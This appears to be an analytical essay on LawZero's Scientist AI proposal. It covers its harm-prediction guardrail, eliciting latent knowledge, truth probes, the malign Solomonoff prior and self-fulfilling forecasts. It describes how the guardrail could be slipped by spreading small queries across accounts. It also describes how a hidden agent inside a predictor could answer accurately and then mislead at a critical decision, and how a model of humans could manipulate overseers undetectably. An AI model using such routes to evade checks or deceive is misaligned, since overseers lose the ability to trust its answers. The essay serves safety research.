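The guardrail estimates what would happen if the system released its answer. The designers first specify a harmful event $H$. The Predictor then estimates the probability of $H$ twice, once supposing that the system releases the answer $q$ and once supposing that it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

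$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{context, release } q) - \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{context, withhold})$$

If $\Delta$ is at least as large as a threshold $\alpha$, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to one of the specified harms, so the system returns no prediction.

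Now suppose that releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. Then

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.004}{0.996} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx -5.52 + 6.91 = 1.39$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail acts once the predicted odds of harm are about 1.65 times the starting odds. If the starting risk is 0.1%, it acts at a predicted risk of about 0.165%.

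Because the rule measures relative changes, it treats rare and common harms very differently. An answer that raises a risk from 40% to 50% has a $\Delta$ of only 0.41, so the system releases it, even though it adds 10 percentage points of risk and the withheld answer added only 0.3. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million has a $\Delta$ of 0.69. A guardrail that applied the formula literally would withhold it, along with answers to a great many ordinary medical questions. When Bengio and colleagues define their limit on a whole deployment's risk, they move extreme probabilities to a fixed minimum or maximum before taking log-odds. If the guardrail did this with a minimum of 1 in 10,000, both of the tiny risks would count as 1 in 10,000 and $\Delta$ would be zero. The designers' choice of minimum would then determine which small risks the guardrail ignores.

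Repeated questions are a harder problem for persuasion, because an answer about one message and one voter adds very little risk. Suppose that each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.005, a hundredth of the guardrail's threshold. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which raises a risk of 0.1% to about 13% without triggering the guardrail. The 2026 paper acknowledges that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and suggests dividing a total risk budget among them. With a budget of 0.5 for 1,000 answers, each could add only 0.0005, and the Predictor's errors may well be larger. The guardrail can also take a user's earlier questions into account, but this helps little if a campaign spreads its questions over many accounts.

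The designers also have to decide what counts as harm. Persuading voters is a legitimate part of elections, so $H$ can't simply be the event that a voter's mind was changed. It would have to be something like "a voter acts on a false belief that the message gave him". Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful events an important and very difficult normative question, which they leave to people. They also assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. For example, a patient who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together and gets no prediction may take both.

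The guardrail relies heavily on speaker models because the harm from releasing a toxin recipe depends on who is asking and why, and the harm from a medical answer depends on what the patient will do after reading it.

### The case against modeling people

An alternative is to build systems that know as little as possible about people. In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, but several of their arguments also apply to LawZero's later design.

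Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a good model of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and the reviewers like it. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, their approval is good evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what reviewers tend to approve of, they may like the design because it suits their tastes. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, so that his score comes to measure his skill at exams more than his knowledge of the subject. Likewise, a reader's approval of an explanation from the Explainer is weaker evidence that the explanation is good if the system that wrote it has a good model of readers.

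They also worry about bugs. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." The ranking program supports this, because one sorting command turns honest estimates of what voters will believe into a working persuader. A bug could make a similar change by accident. Suppose a program is meant to discard messages with a high probability of deceiving patients, but the programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than". The program now discards the honest messages and sends the deceptive ones. The same mistake in a system that modelled only bridges might be disastrous for bridges, but it wouldn't find the lies that patients are most likely to believe.

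Kumar and Garrabrant add that modeling people may produce unexpected agents inside a system, because people are agents, but they think this raises the risk only slightly. A detailed enough model of a person might also be able to suffer.

In a conversation published by Bensinger (2021) as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, Garrabrant worried less that a system would suddenly switch from modeling people to manipulating them than that overseers couldn't tell which it was doing. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, people might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he had no hope that they could distinguish an honest system that models humans from a manipulative one.

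Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation. He thought the task largely determines how much a system models people, so developers could favor physics and engineering over sales and marketing. But he considered a plan that involved very little human modeling much less likely to succeed. In a summary of the conversation, he pointed out that avoiding human models also has a drawback for safety, because a system whose reasoning people supervise will probably learn about its supervisors.

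Kumar and Garrabrant listed serious difficulties with their own proposal, including that it is hard to define a useful task without referring to what people want. Even a transit system has to serve passengers. They advised developers to decide early whether a system will model people at all, because one that does should do it very well. LawZero's choice of training data determines the answer for its Predictor, which will learn about people because it learns from records of what they said.

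Letting the Predictor learn about people is probably the right choice for the questions LawZero wants to answer. Most of what anyone knows about a new medicine comes from people with something to gain or lose, and a system ignorant of people could not weigh what they say. One commenter on the conversation suggested a compromise, an AI with unlimited skill at physical tasks but the social understanding of a five-year-old. Such a system would be bad at persuading people, but it would also believe whatever a medicine's seller said. A Predictor trained only on measurements and proofs could still estimate whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, and for such work Kumar and Garrabrant's advice looks sound. But a guardrail using that Predictor would have to assign the same risk to a toxin recipe whether a pharmacist or a poisoner had asked for it.

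## Whether a truth question can turn into a prediction of human opinion

The Predictor would learn about most subjects from what people say about them. When asked whether a statement is true, it might therefore estimate whether a careful person would *call* it true. That estimate differs from the probability that the statement is true when careful people are mistaken or have been deceived. Suppose that a seller has misled most doctors about his medicine, and the evidence supports a 21% chance that it is safe. A Predictor that reports what doctors believe might answer 90%. A patient who takes the Predictor to be neutral could then be misled by the seller's deception, even though he saw only a number and no persuasive text.

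### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this failure with an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. The AI's predictor takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Those actions might include replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, because the video would look just as good.

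If the predictor can predict what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must include the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge." The obvious method is to add a second output, a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in situations that people can't follow.

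Two different reporters would get the same loss in that training. A *direct translator* infers where the diamond is from the predictor's internal state and puts the answer in human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. People are right about the simple situations, so both reporters give the same answers. Once the AI finds a way to swap the diamond undetectably, the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes". If the people labeling the training examples make any mistakes, the simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

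Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case and did not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce. One plausible counterexample was therefore enough to reject a proposal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a lot while still reflecting only what a person could know.

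LawZero's design blocks one way the Predictor could become the simulator. The data records a doctor's verdict on a medicine as something the doctor said, so copying the doctor's mistake doesn't help the Predictor when the question is about the medicine itself. But the simulator can still do as well as the translator on any record consistent with both.

The failure also matters less when the imagined judge is better. A judge who had read all the data and reasoned perfectly would report the posterior. For an ordinary question about a medicine, a good prediction of what a careful pharmacologist would conclude is a useful answer. The serious errors would come on questions that even careful people get wrong, which are also where a more capable system would be most valuable.

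### Which training records separate the two rules

In training, the Predictor estimates the probability of some records from others. The table compares a Predictor that uses "This medicine is safe" to mean that the medicine is safe (the truth rule) with one that uses the sentence to mean that careful doctors think the medicine is safe (the opinion rule).

| Training record | Which rule predicts it better | Reason |
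|---|---|---|
| A trial goes as careful doctors expected | Neither | Truth and opinion agree |
| A trial surprises careful doctors | Truth | Opinion pointed the wrong way |
| A program's output contradicts what careful people would have guessed | Truth | Opinion pointed the wrong way |
| A seller calls the medicine safe | Neither | He would write this anyway |
| Many doctors call the medicine safe, and they are right | Neither | Their opinion explains their words |
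| Many doctors call the medicine safe, and they are wrong | Neither | Their opinion explains their words |
| The rewriting program marks a mistaken textbook conclusion as a verified fact | Opinion | The record copies the mistake |

The last row reintroduces the labeling errors that worried Christiano and colleagues. If the program that rewrites the data accepts a conclusion as fact because experts agree on it, the resulting record is a human judgment worded as a fact.

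Statements from 100 doctors, or any other number, can't by themselves distinguish between two theories of how the doctors form their views. On theory A, each doctor independently judges whether a medicine is safe and is right 95% of the time. On theory B, the doctors share an opinion that is right 90% of the time, and each doctor repeats it 95% of the time. If the medicine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, both theories give the same probability to every possible set of reports. But when 95 doctors call the medicine safe and five don't, its safety is practically certain on theory A and 90% likely on theory B. Theory A is also simpler, so it has a higher prior probability, but its estimate of whether the medicine is safe is in effect an estimate of the doctors' shared opinion.

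One verified case in which nearly all the doctors were wrong would rule out theory A, which gives such a case a probability below $10^{-100}$. More generally, the evidence for the truth rule over the opinion rule is a sum over the verified records:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{verified records} \mid \text{truth rule})}{P(\text{verified records} \mid \text{opinion rule})} = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{t_i}{o_i}$$

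Here $t_i$ and $o_i$ are the probabilities that the two rules give to record $i$, based on the records before it. Where careful people are right, the two are about equal and the record adds nothing. If the truth rule gives a surprising trial result a probability of 0.8 and the opinion rule gives it 0.1, that result adds three bits. Ten such results add 30 bits, which makes the truth rule about a billion times more probable than it was relative to the opinion rule. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

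A capable Predictor would probably represent both the truth and human opinion about it. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on false equations, and it seemed to represent both the true answer and the speaker's answer. The Predictor's training then has to determine whether the words "This medicine is safe" refer to the truth or to the opinion.

### Subjects that nobody measures

For some subjects, the sum has no terms. Nobody can directly observe whether a minister meant to mislead parliament, so the data would consist of speeches, letters, articles and denials, which are all communication acts. A medicine whose harm appears after twenty years is in a similar position until then.

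On subjects that people don't measure, the Predictor has to apply what it learned about factual syntax elsewhere. If it has seen trials overturn medical opinion, it may learn the general lesson that shared opinions can be wrong. But a mixed rule fits the records equally well, where the Predictor reports the truth on subjects that people measure and careful opinion on everything else. A good argument in LawZero's favor is that the mixed rule takes longer to describe. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, a prior that halves with every bit makes the mixed rule about a million times less probable than the plain truth rule.

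But the exception may take far fewer bits to describe than that. A network that predicts text well has probably already learned to distinguish subjects people measure from subjects they argue about. If it can reuse that distinction by adding only three bits, the factor is only eight. Neural networks also don't follow a description-length prior exactly, so we can't use this arithmetic to determine which rule training would find.

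Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to statements that have a definite truth value. They don't promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing. That limit is reasonable, but questions about motives and slow harms do have definite answers, and people often need them.

### What LawZero relies on

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether factual syntax will still work in fields where the Predictor has hardly ever seen it. Part of their reply is Requirement 4.6, which gives every claim a truth variable for the Predictor to estimate, even in a field without verified facts. They acknowledge that the requirement only helps to keep truth separate from assertion, and that the truth variable gets its meaning from its relations to everything else in the data. They need two assumptions for the variable to get its meaning this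 way.

Assumption 4.10 is that factual variables will dominate the explanations, and the compression argument supports it. Facts usually cause beliefs, but a doctor's belief about a patient's liver is a more direct cause of what she writes than the liver's actual state. Theories A and B both have a factual variable at their center and fit the reports equally well, but in theory A that variable behaves like an opinion.

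Assumption 4.11 holds that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage*, which means that it won't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justify doing so. This is a modest requirement. Suppose that the Predictor gives a 60% chance that "safe" refers to the medicine and a 40% chance that it refers to what doctors think. With 21% on the first reading and 90% on the second, its answer is

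$$0.6 \times 0.21 + 0.4 \times 0.90 \approx 0.49$$

This answer is still badly wrong, but it is less dangerous than a confident 90%.

The main support for this assumption is what Bengio and colleagues call semantic anchoring, the argument that a strange hidden meaning would not fit all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and related claims in the data. I find this convincing as a way to rule out arbitrary meanings, but much less convincing as a way to rule out the possibility that the model is predicting a careful person's opinion. Such an opinion also stays the same under paraphrase and translation, and it mostly agrees with the person's other opinions. Only measurements, and deductions too long for people to have made, reliably separate opinion from truth.

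The same weakness affects some of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose. They would check whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when questions are reworded, and would compare paired statements such as "This medicine is safe" and "A doctor said that this medicine is safe". If the Predictor gave these probabilities of 21% and 90%, it would clearly not be repeating what the typical doctor says. But it might still be predicting an unusually careful doctor, who would also say 21%. They also propose testing the Predictor in fields that consist mostly of communication acts, but in those fields the testers often don't know the truth either.

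Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that a partial solution is enough for safety. In the worst case, he said, the system would express certainty only about things that people could also deduce and would answer "unknown" about other things it knows, but its confident answers would be trustworthy. This argument covers statements that follow from the verified data. For uncertain statements, such as predictions of harm, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies in a certain range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, because that question has a definite mathematical answer. A correct answer still doesn't settle what the statement means. If "safe" refers to doctors' opinion, the range describes the probability that doctors consider something safe, not the probability that it is safe. The 2026 paper therefore rests this step on Assumption 4.11.

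Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements, so the Explainer would never list them. Bengio and colleagues add that misunderstandings of words are dangerous only when they combine to permit a particular harm, so isolated ones don't threaten their safety argument. But errors copied from human opinion are rarely isolated. If every expert overlooks the same danger, a guardrail that predicts expert opinion will underestimate that danger in every related question, even if nothing in the network aims at harm.

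### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard demonstration that language models repeat human mistakes. It consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models did better on most other language tasks, but the largest were generally the least truthful on this one. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes sense if the models learned the false answers from human text, since larger models learn that text better.

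All the models in that test are long obsolete. They were also asked to write an answer, and a false answer did not show that the network lacked the true one. Researchers have since tried to read the truth directly from the network's internal state.

### Truth probes that find an opinion

Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which tries to find what a model knows without using any correct answers. It takes a question and makes two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". A probe reads the network's state on each text and assigns it a probability $p$. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

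$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that few things in a network besides knowledge would keep both penalties low.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency conditions by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to whichever answer a character called Alice believes and 0 to the other. The two probabilities add up to one and neither is near 0.5, so the loss is zero. The same holds for a probe that tracks whether the question contains an even number of words.

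They then showed that this happens in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, probes found by unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time. When the text included Alice's opinion of the review, the probes identified her opinion.

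In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. When a new text was about a company and Alice had not yet answered, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. These probes remained accurate on other topics and differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly still found the right answer.

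These results have limits. In the film experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion very prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probe might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. Most importantly, a probe trained with correct answers worked well in all their experiments, so the networks did contain information about the truth, even though consistency alone did not identify it.

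This matters for LawZero because its training objective also penalizes inconsistency, as do the tests Potash ran on existing models. In fields with many measurements, verified facts serve as the correct answers, so the Predictor resembles the probe that worked. But for the minister's intentions, it has to rely mostly on consistency. Farquhar and colleagues expected stronger consistency conditions to have the same problem, because a powerful model will represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can also be consistent.

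Probes trained on correct answers have improved since then. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports probes that rank a true statement above a false one 99% of the time for Qwen 3 8B and 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also found a direction in the network's state that separates false statements people of a past era believed from false statements they didn't. It was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth, so the network seems to represent old opinions separately from facts, which is encouraging for LawZero. However, the labels came from present-day knowledge, so the experiment can't show that the probe separates truth from *present-day* opinion. The researchers also warn that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

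*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test that closely follows the logic of the table. The researchers gave models example claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". A model could sort these claims by what is true or by what sounds true. The researchers then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models jumped back and forth between these two ways of sorting without steady improvement. Further training on ordinary text therefore can't be relied on to settle which one a model uses.

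*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that a model's direction for truth also changes with the surrounding text, and changes more when that text contradicts what the model has learned. A probe fitted to plain statements may therefore be less reliable on a page full of a seller's false claims.

Chat models can also make the opposite mistake, treating a question about a person's opinion as a question about the world. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) describes tests in which a user states a belief and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is always yes, but almost all the models did worse when the belief was false, and Mixtral 8x22B sometimes answered "No". The researchers suspect that training for factual accuracy causes this. Ordinary wording evidently doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of question, which is a reason to give each its own syntax.

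### What networks learn from source labels

All of these models learned from text without reliable labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, notes that developers usually mix documents without identifying their sources, so a model has to tell them apart mainly by superficial features of style. LawZero would attach a source, a venue and a date to every communication act.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn from such labels which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked training texts with random character strings that indicated how useful each text was. Nobody told the models what the strings meant. In later training, the models made more use of new text when it had the string for useful text. This happened in both pretrained networks and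 networks trained from scratch, and was stronger in larger models.

But a text can help a model predict the rest of its data without being true. For example, a source that repeats a popular mistake can be very useful in data where most people make the same mistake. Verified facts would correct this problem for LawZero's Predictor only on subjects that have enough of them.

Experiments with source labels in pretraining have mostly measured how quickly a network learns. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given each document's web address did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for topic and format, and scores for educational quality, made no noticeable difference. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, web addresses helped at every size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The addresses seem mainly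 to help networks group pages by source. This is a first step toward learning which sources are reliable, but neither experiment shows that the networks went further.

Labels could also do some harm, as they did with short prompts in the artificial languages of Higuchi and colleagues. A query in factual syntax might cause the same difficulty because it is often short and names no source. However, LawZero's Predictor would be trained on factual statements without sources throughout its training.

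### Claims that the training data mark as false

An attribution helps only if the Predictor can learn that someone made a claim without coming to believe it. Existing language models are bad at this. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts. In some versions, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized them as false, but training on the documents still made the models believe the claims more. The notices weakened this effect only for the most outrageous claims.

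Something similar might happen to the Predictor. To learn the record "The seller wrote: This medicine is safe", the network has to process the words "This medicine is safe", and semantic anchoring depends on those words having the same internal representation in a claim as in a fact. Because of that shared representation, learning the claim could also raise the probability the Predictor assigns to the same words in factual syntax. If so, every copy of the press release would slightly raise the Predictor's answer, which contextualization is supposed to prevent.

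LawZero has two reasons to expect better results. Its Predictor would train on attributed claims from the start, whereas the models in these experiments had already learned from huge amounts of unattributed text. Its objective would also separate the estimate of a claim's truth from the fact that someone made it, which next-token training does not do.

Special training can teach even an existing model a claim's status separately from the claim itself. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) describes a module built to edit the updates a model receives while it learns planted content, so that the model also learns what kind of content it is. When every question raised the planted claim, the model named its source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim, compared with 10% on a more varied set of questions. It never mentioned the source when answering neutral questions. The model seems to have learned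 the claim's status as a fact it could use when relevant.

A marker can also make models accept falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to treat false statements in the prompt as true. The test claims, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan", came from two public datasets not used in training. Models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of them without citing the prompt as the source. This suggests that a network can learn a mark meaning "treat this as true" and apply it to new material, and that a Predictor would accept as true whatever the rewriting program wrongly placed in factual syntax.

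### Which results apply to a new Predictor

None of these experiments trained a network from the start on records that all distinguish facts from claims and treat the truth of each claim as a separate variable. The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues applies most directly, because it doesn't depend on how a network learned. It implies that LawZero can't rely on consistency alone to make factual syntax refer to facts. The networks that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained from scratch are also relevant, since they learned from labels which text to use.

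The false answers in *TruthfulQA* and the confused answers about users' beliefs came from models trained on unlabeled text, and contextualization might well prevent both. The experiments with disclaimers are relevant mainly to the easier test of fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data. If that model still treated attributed claims as true, its earlier training could be the cause, so the result would be weak evidence about a Predictor trained from scratch.

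Comparing the new model with existing ones, as Bengio suggested, is also a doubtful check. It would reveal a bizarre change of meaning, but it could miss a change from truth to careful opinion, because an ordinary language model may not distinguish the two either.

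## Whether a hidden agent or a self-fulfilling answer could still steer people

Even if the Predictor uses "This medicine is safe" to refer to a fact about the medicine rather than someone's opinion, its answers could steer people without imitating a speaker. One of the theories it averages over might contain an agent that predicts accurately until a wrong answer would serve its goals. Publishing a prediction can also change what people do in ways that make it come true. Contextualization doesn't prevent either problem, because neither depends on confusing a claim with a fact.

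### Agents inside a theory

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that an ideal Bayesian predictor could come under the influence of agents that exist only inside the theories it considers. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to any string of symbols by adding up the weights of all the computer programs that print it:

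$$P(\text{string}) = \sum_{\text{programs that print it}} 2^{-\text{length of program}}$$

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in the prior Bengio suggested for Scientist AI. The program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

Xu asks which short programs would predict what a particular person types next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard, which may take fewer bits because the universe started out simpler than the room is now. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and prints whatever they choose to send. If their universe is simple enough, the third program could be the shortest, and they would then control part of the prediction. They would have reason to predict accurately at first, so that their program kept its weight in the prediction,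 and then to send something false when someone was about to base an important decision on the answer.

The shortest way to do something is often as roundabout as this sounds. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python that makes programmers type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command to run it. If the strict language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass them.

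Xu guesses that a universe with agents in it could take as little as 16 bytes to specify, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, together with a starting pattern and a way of reading off the output. He thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe the situation of someone using this prior to make an important decision, so the agents would add little to the total. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the argument with our own civilization as the agents. In his version, we last a very long time and come to believe that we exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the prior.

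Bayes' rule doesn't remove such a theory while it predicts well. If a plain theory and a theory with a hidden agent have given the same probability to all the data so far, their relative weight is still what it was in the prior:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent theory} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{plain theory} \mid \text{data})} = 2^{L_{\text{plain}} - L_{\text{agent}}}$$

where each $L$ is a length in bits. Suppose that the plain theory gives a medicine a 21% chance of being safe, and that the agent wants people to take it and makes its own theory predict 99%. If the agent theory is ten bits longer, averaging the two gives 21.1%, and the agent has achieved almost nothing. If the two theories are equally long, the average is 60%. Later trials would expose the false prediction and destroy the agent theory's weight, but by then people would have taken the medicine.

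### How much weight such a theory could have

Xu argues that a program can predict well and then turn malign without containing an instruction to switch. The program specifies only a universe, and the agents who evolve there work out the strategy themselves. Xu is responding to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts well, because it needs the extra instruction.

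Agents in different universes would also want different things, but Xu thinks their influence need not cancel out. A program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally influential universes could share the gains if each had a 1% chance of interfering.

It is also unclear how the agents would control what the program prints, since the simplest ways to read data from a universe start at its beginning, long before it contains any agents. Christiano answers that every theory faces this difficulty. A program that simulates our universe to predict someone's typing must also start reading at an awkward time and place, so the difficulty doesn't count against the agents in particular.

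Computation seems a more serious obstacle. The agents would have to simulate other universes in enough detail to know which decisions to influence, which would take resources they could use for something else they value. The blogger nostalgebraist, who has never found Christiano's argument convincing, raised the general issue in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. In the discussion that followed, one side argued that the agents must be able to understand a predictor well enough to control it, while using much less computing power than the predictor does. The other side agreed that a malign theory must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor containing it, but replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

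Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason, described in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He argued that if a perfect reasoner concludes that it may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and that calling the result an attack is misleading. He has since partly changed his mind. His original objection concerns whether the reasoning is sound, but a patient needs the answer to be right. If nobody is simulating us, an answer that takes the simulators' plans into account is wrong about the medicine.

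I doubt that a trained network would contain anything like Xu's simulated universes, because it has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, while the Solomonoff prior has no such limit. But LawZero can't dismiss the argument just by pointing out that its Predictor isn't a Solomonoff predictor, because training aims at the exact posterior, and the theories behind that posterior can include computer code of any length. If that posterior is malign, approximating it more closely may be more dangerous.

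### Modeling a malicious agent without being one

Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being one itself, because updating on data gives it no goal for the effects of its answers. If a theory with a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover this by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. The guardrail would also become more cautious, since such a theory should predict the harm the agent will do.

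This works well for agents in our own world. If the posterior gives a 30% chance that a manufacturer hid deaths in its trials, that possibility raises the predicted harm of recommending its medicine. But Xu's agents choose what their theory predicts, including how much harm an answer would do. If they want the system to release an answer, they will make the theory assign a low probability to harm. Asking for explanations could still reveal how much weight the theory has, if someone thought to ask about it and could put the theory into words.

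The remaining claim is that malign theories have very little weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest that most causal mechanisms lack the coordinated structure needed for a difficult harmful plan, so the mechanisms that have it should occupy a small part of the space of theories. However, the prior favors short theories, and Xu argues that a short description can generate agents without mentioning them. We therefore can't tell how much weight malign theories have from their rarity alone.

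The paper's safety theorem can't settle the question either. It measures danger by the harm that the posterior predicts, so a malign posterior could pass the theorem's test by predicting no harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and they say that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is a separate question.

### A forecast that makes itself true

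A perfectly neutral set of theories would not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 0.05 probability of failing if the published forecast of failure is below one half. If the forecast is one half or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.9. Publishing either 0.05 or 0.9 would make that forecast correct, so the facts about the bank before publication don't determine which one is correct.

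If the developers score the forecaster on what actually happens, however, they favor one of these forecasts. The expected log loss, using natural logarithms (which give units called nats), is

$$-0.05 \ln 0.05 - 0.95 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.20$$

for the low forecast and

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

for the high one. A training process that minimizes this loss would favor publishing 0.05 and would thereby help to keep the bank open. Most people would welcome that result, but the loss has no term for the depositors' welfare. It favors the outcome that is easier to predict. If a high forecast made failure 99% likely, the high forecast would have a loss of only 0.06, and the same training would favor starting the bank run.

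This can happen even if nobody trains the forecaster by reinforcement learning. Developers might publish forecasts from two versions of a system, each for 1,000 such banks, and keep the version that scores better. The version that published 0.05 would score about 127 nats higher than the version that published 0.9, although both were perfectly calibrated.

Scoring forecasts on outcomes can even reward a wrong forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast of $q$ makes the bank's probability of failure $0.1 + 0.6q$. Only a forecast of 0.25 matches the probability it produces. But the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.05, after which the bank fails about 13% of the time. That forecast is less accurate, but its loss is lower because it makes the outcome more predictable.

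### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed one way to remove this incentive in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a score only when a random device has hidden its answer from everyone. The answer can't influence what happens then, so the best answer is an accurate prediction of a world in which nobody reads it.

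If the bank has a 0.2 probability of failing when nobody sees a forecast, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.2. Publishing that number lowers the actual probability to 0.05, so the answer is wrong once people have read it. If the bank was already in trouble and had a 0.6 probability of failing, the oracle answers 0.6, and publishing that number causes a run. The depositors lose their money even though the oracle had no incentive to cause the run.

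Other researchers have tried to change the scoring rule. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast always gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Under any such rule, the expected score of an accurate forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability, so at most two probabilities can have the same expected score. Designers could adjust a rule so that self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 score equally, but if three forecasts were self-fulfilling, any strictly proper rule would give some a better expected score than others.

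In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed that the best-scoring forecast generally isn't self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided that forecasts have limited influence. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Hudson, a co-author, later proposed having forecasters compete, so that each gains only by beating the others. A more predictable world would help them all equally, so none has a reason to bring it about.

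### Forecasts as interventions

LawZero's approach keeps the results of published answers out of training and has the Predictor estimate them instead. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training question roughly like this: if you were to answer $q$, though you may give a different answer, how probable would the event be? The Predictor must answer this for many values of $q$. For the bank, it should give 0.05 for every $q$ below one half and 0.9 for the rest.

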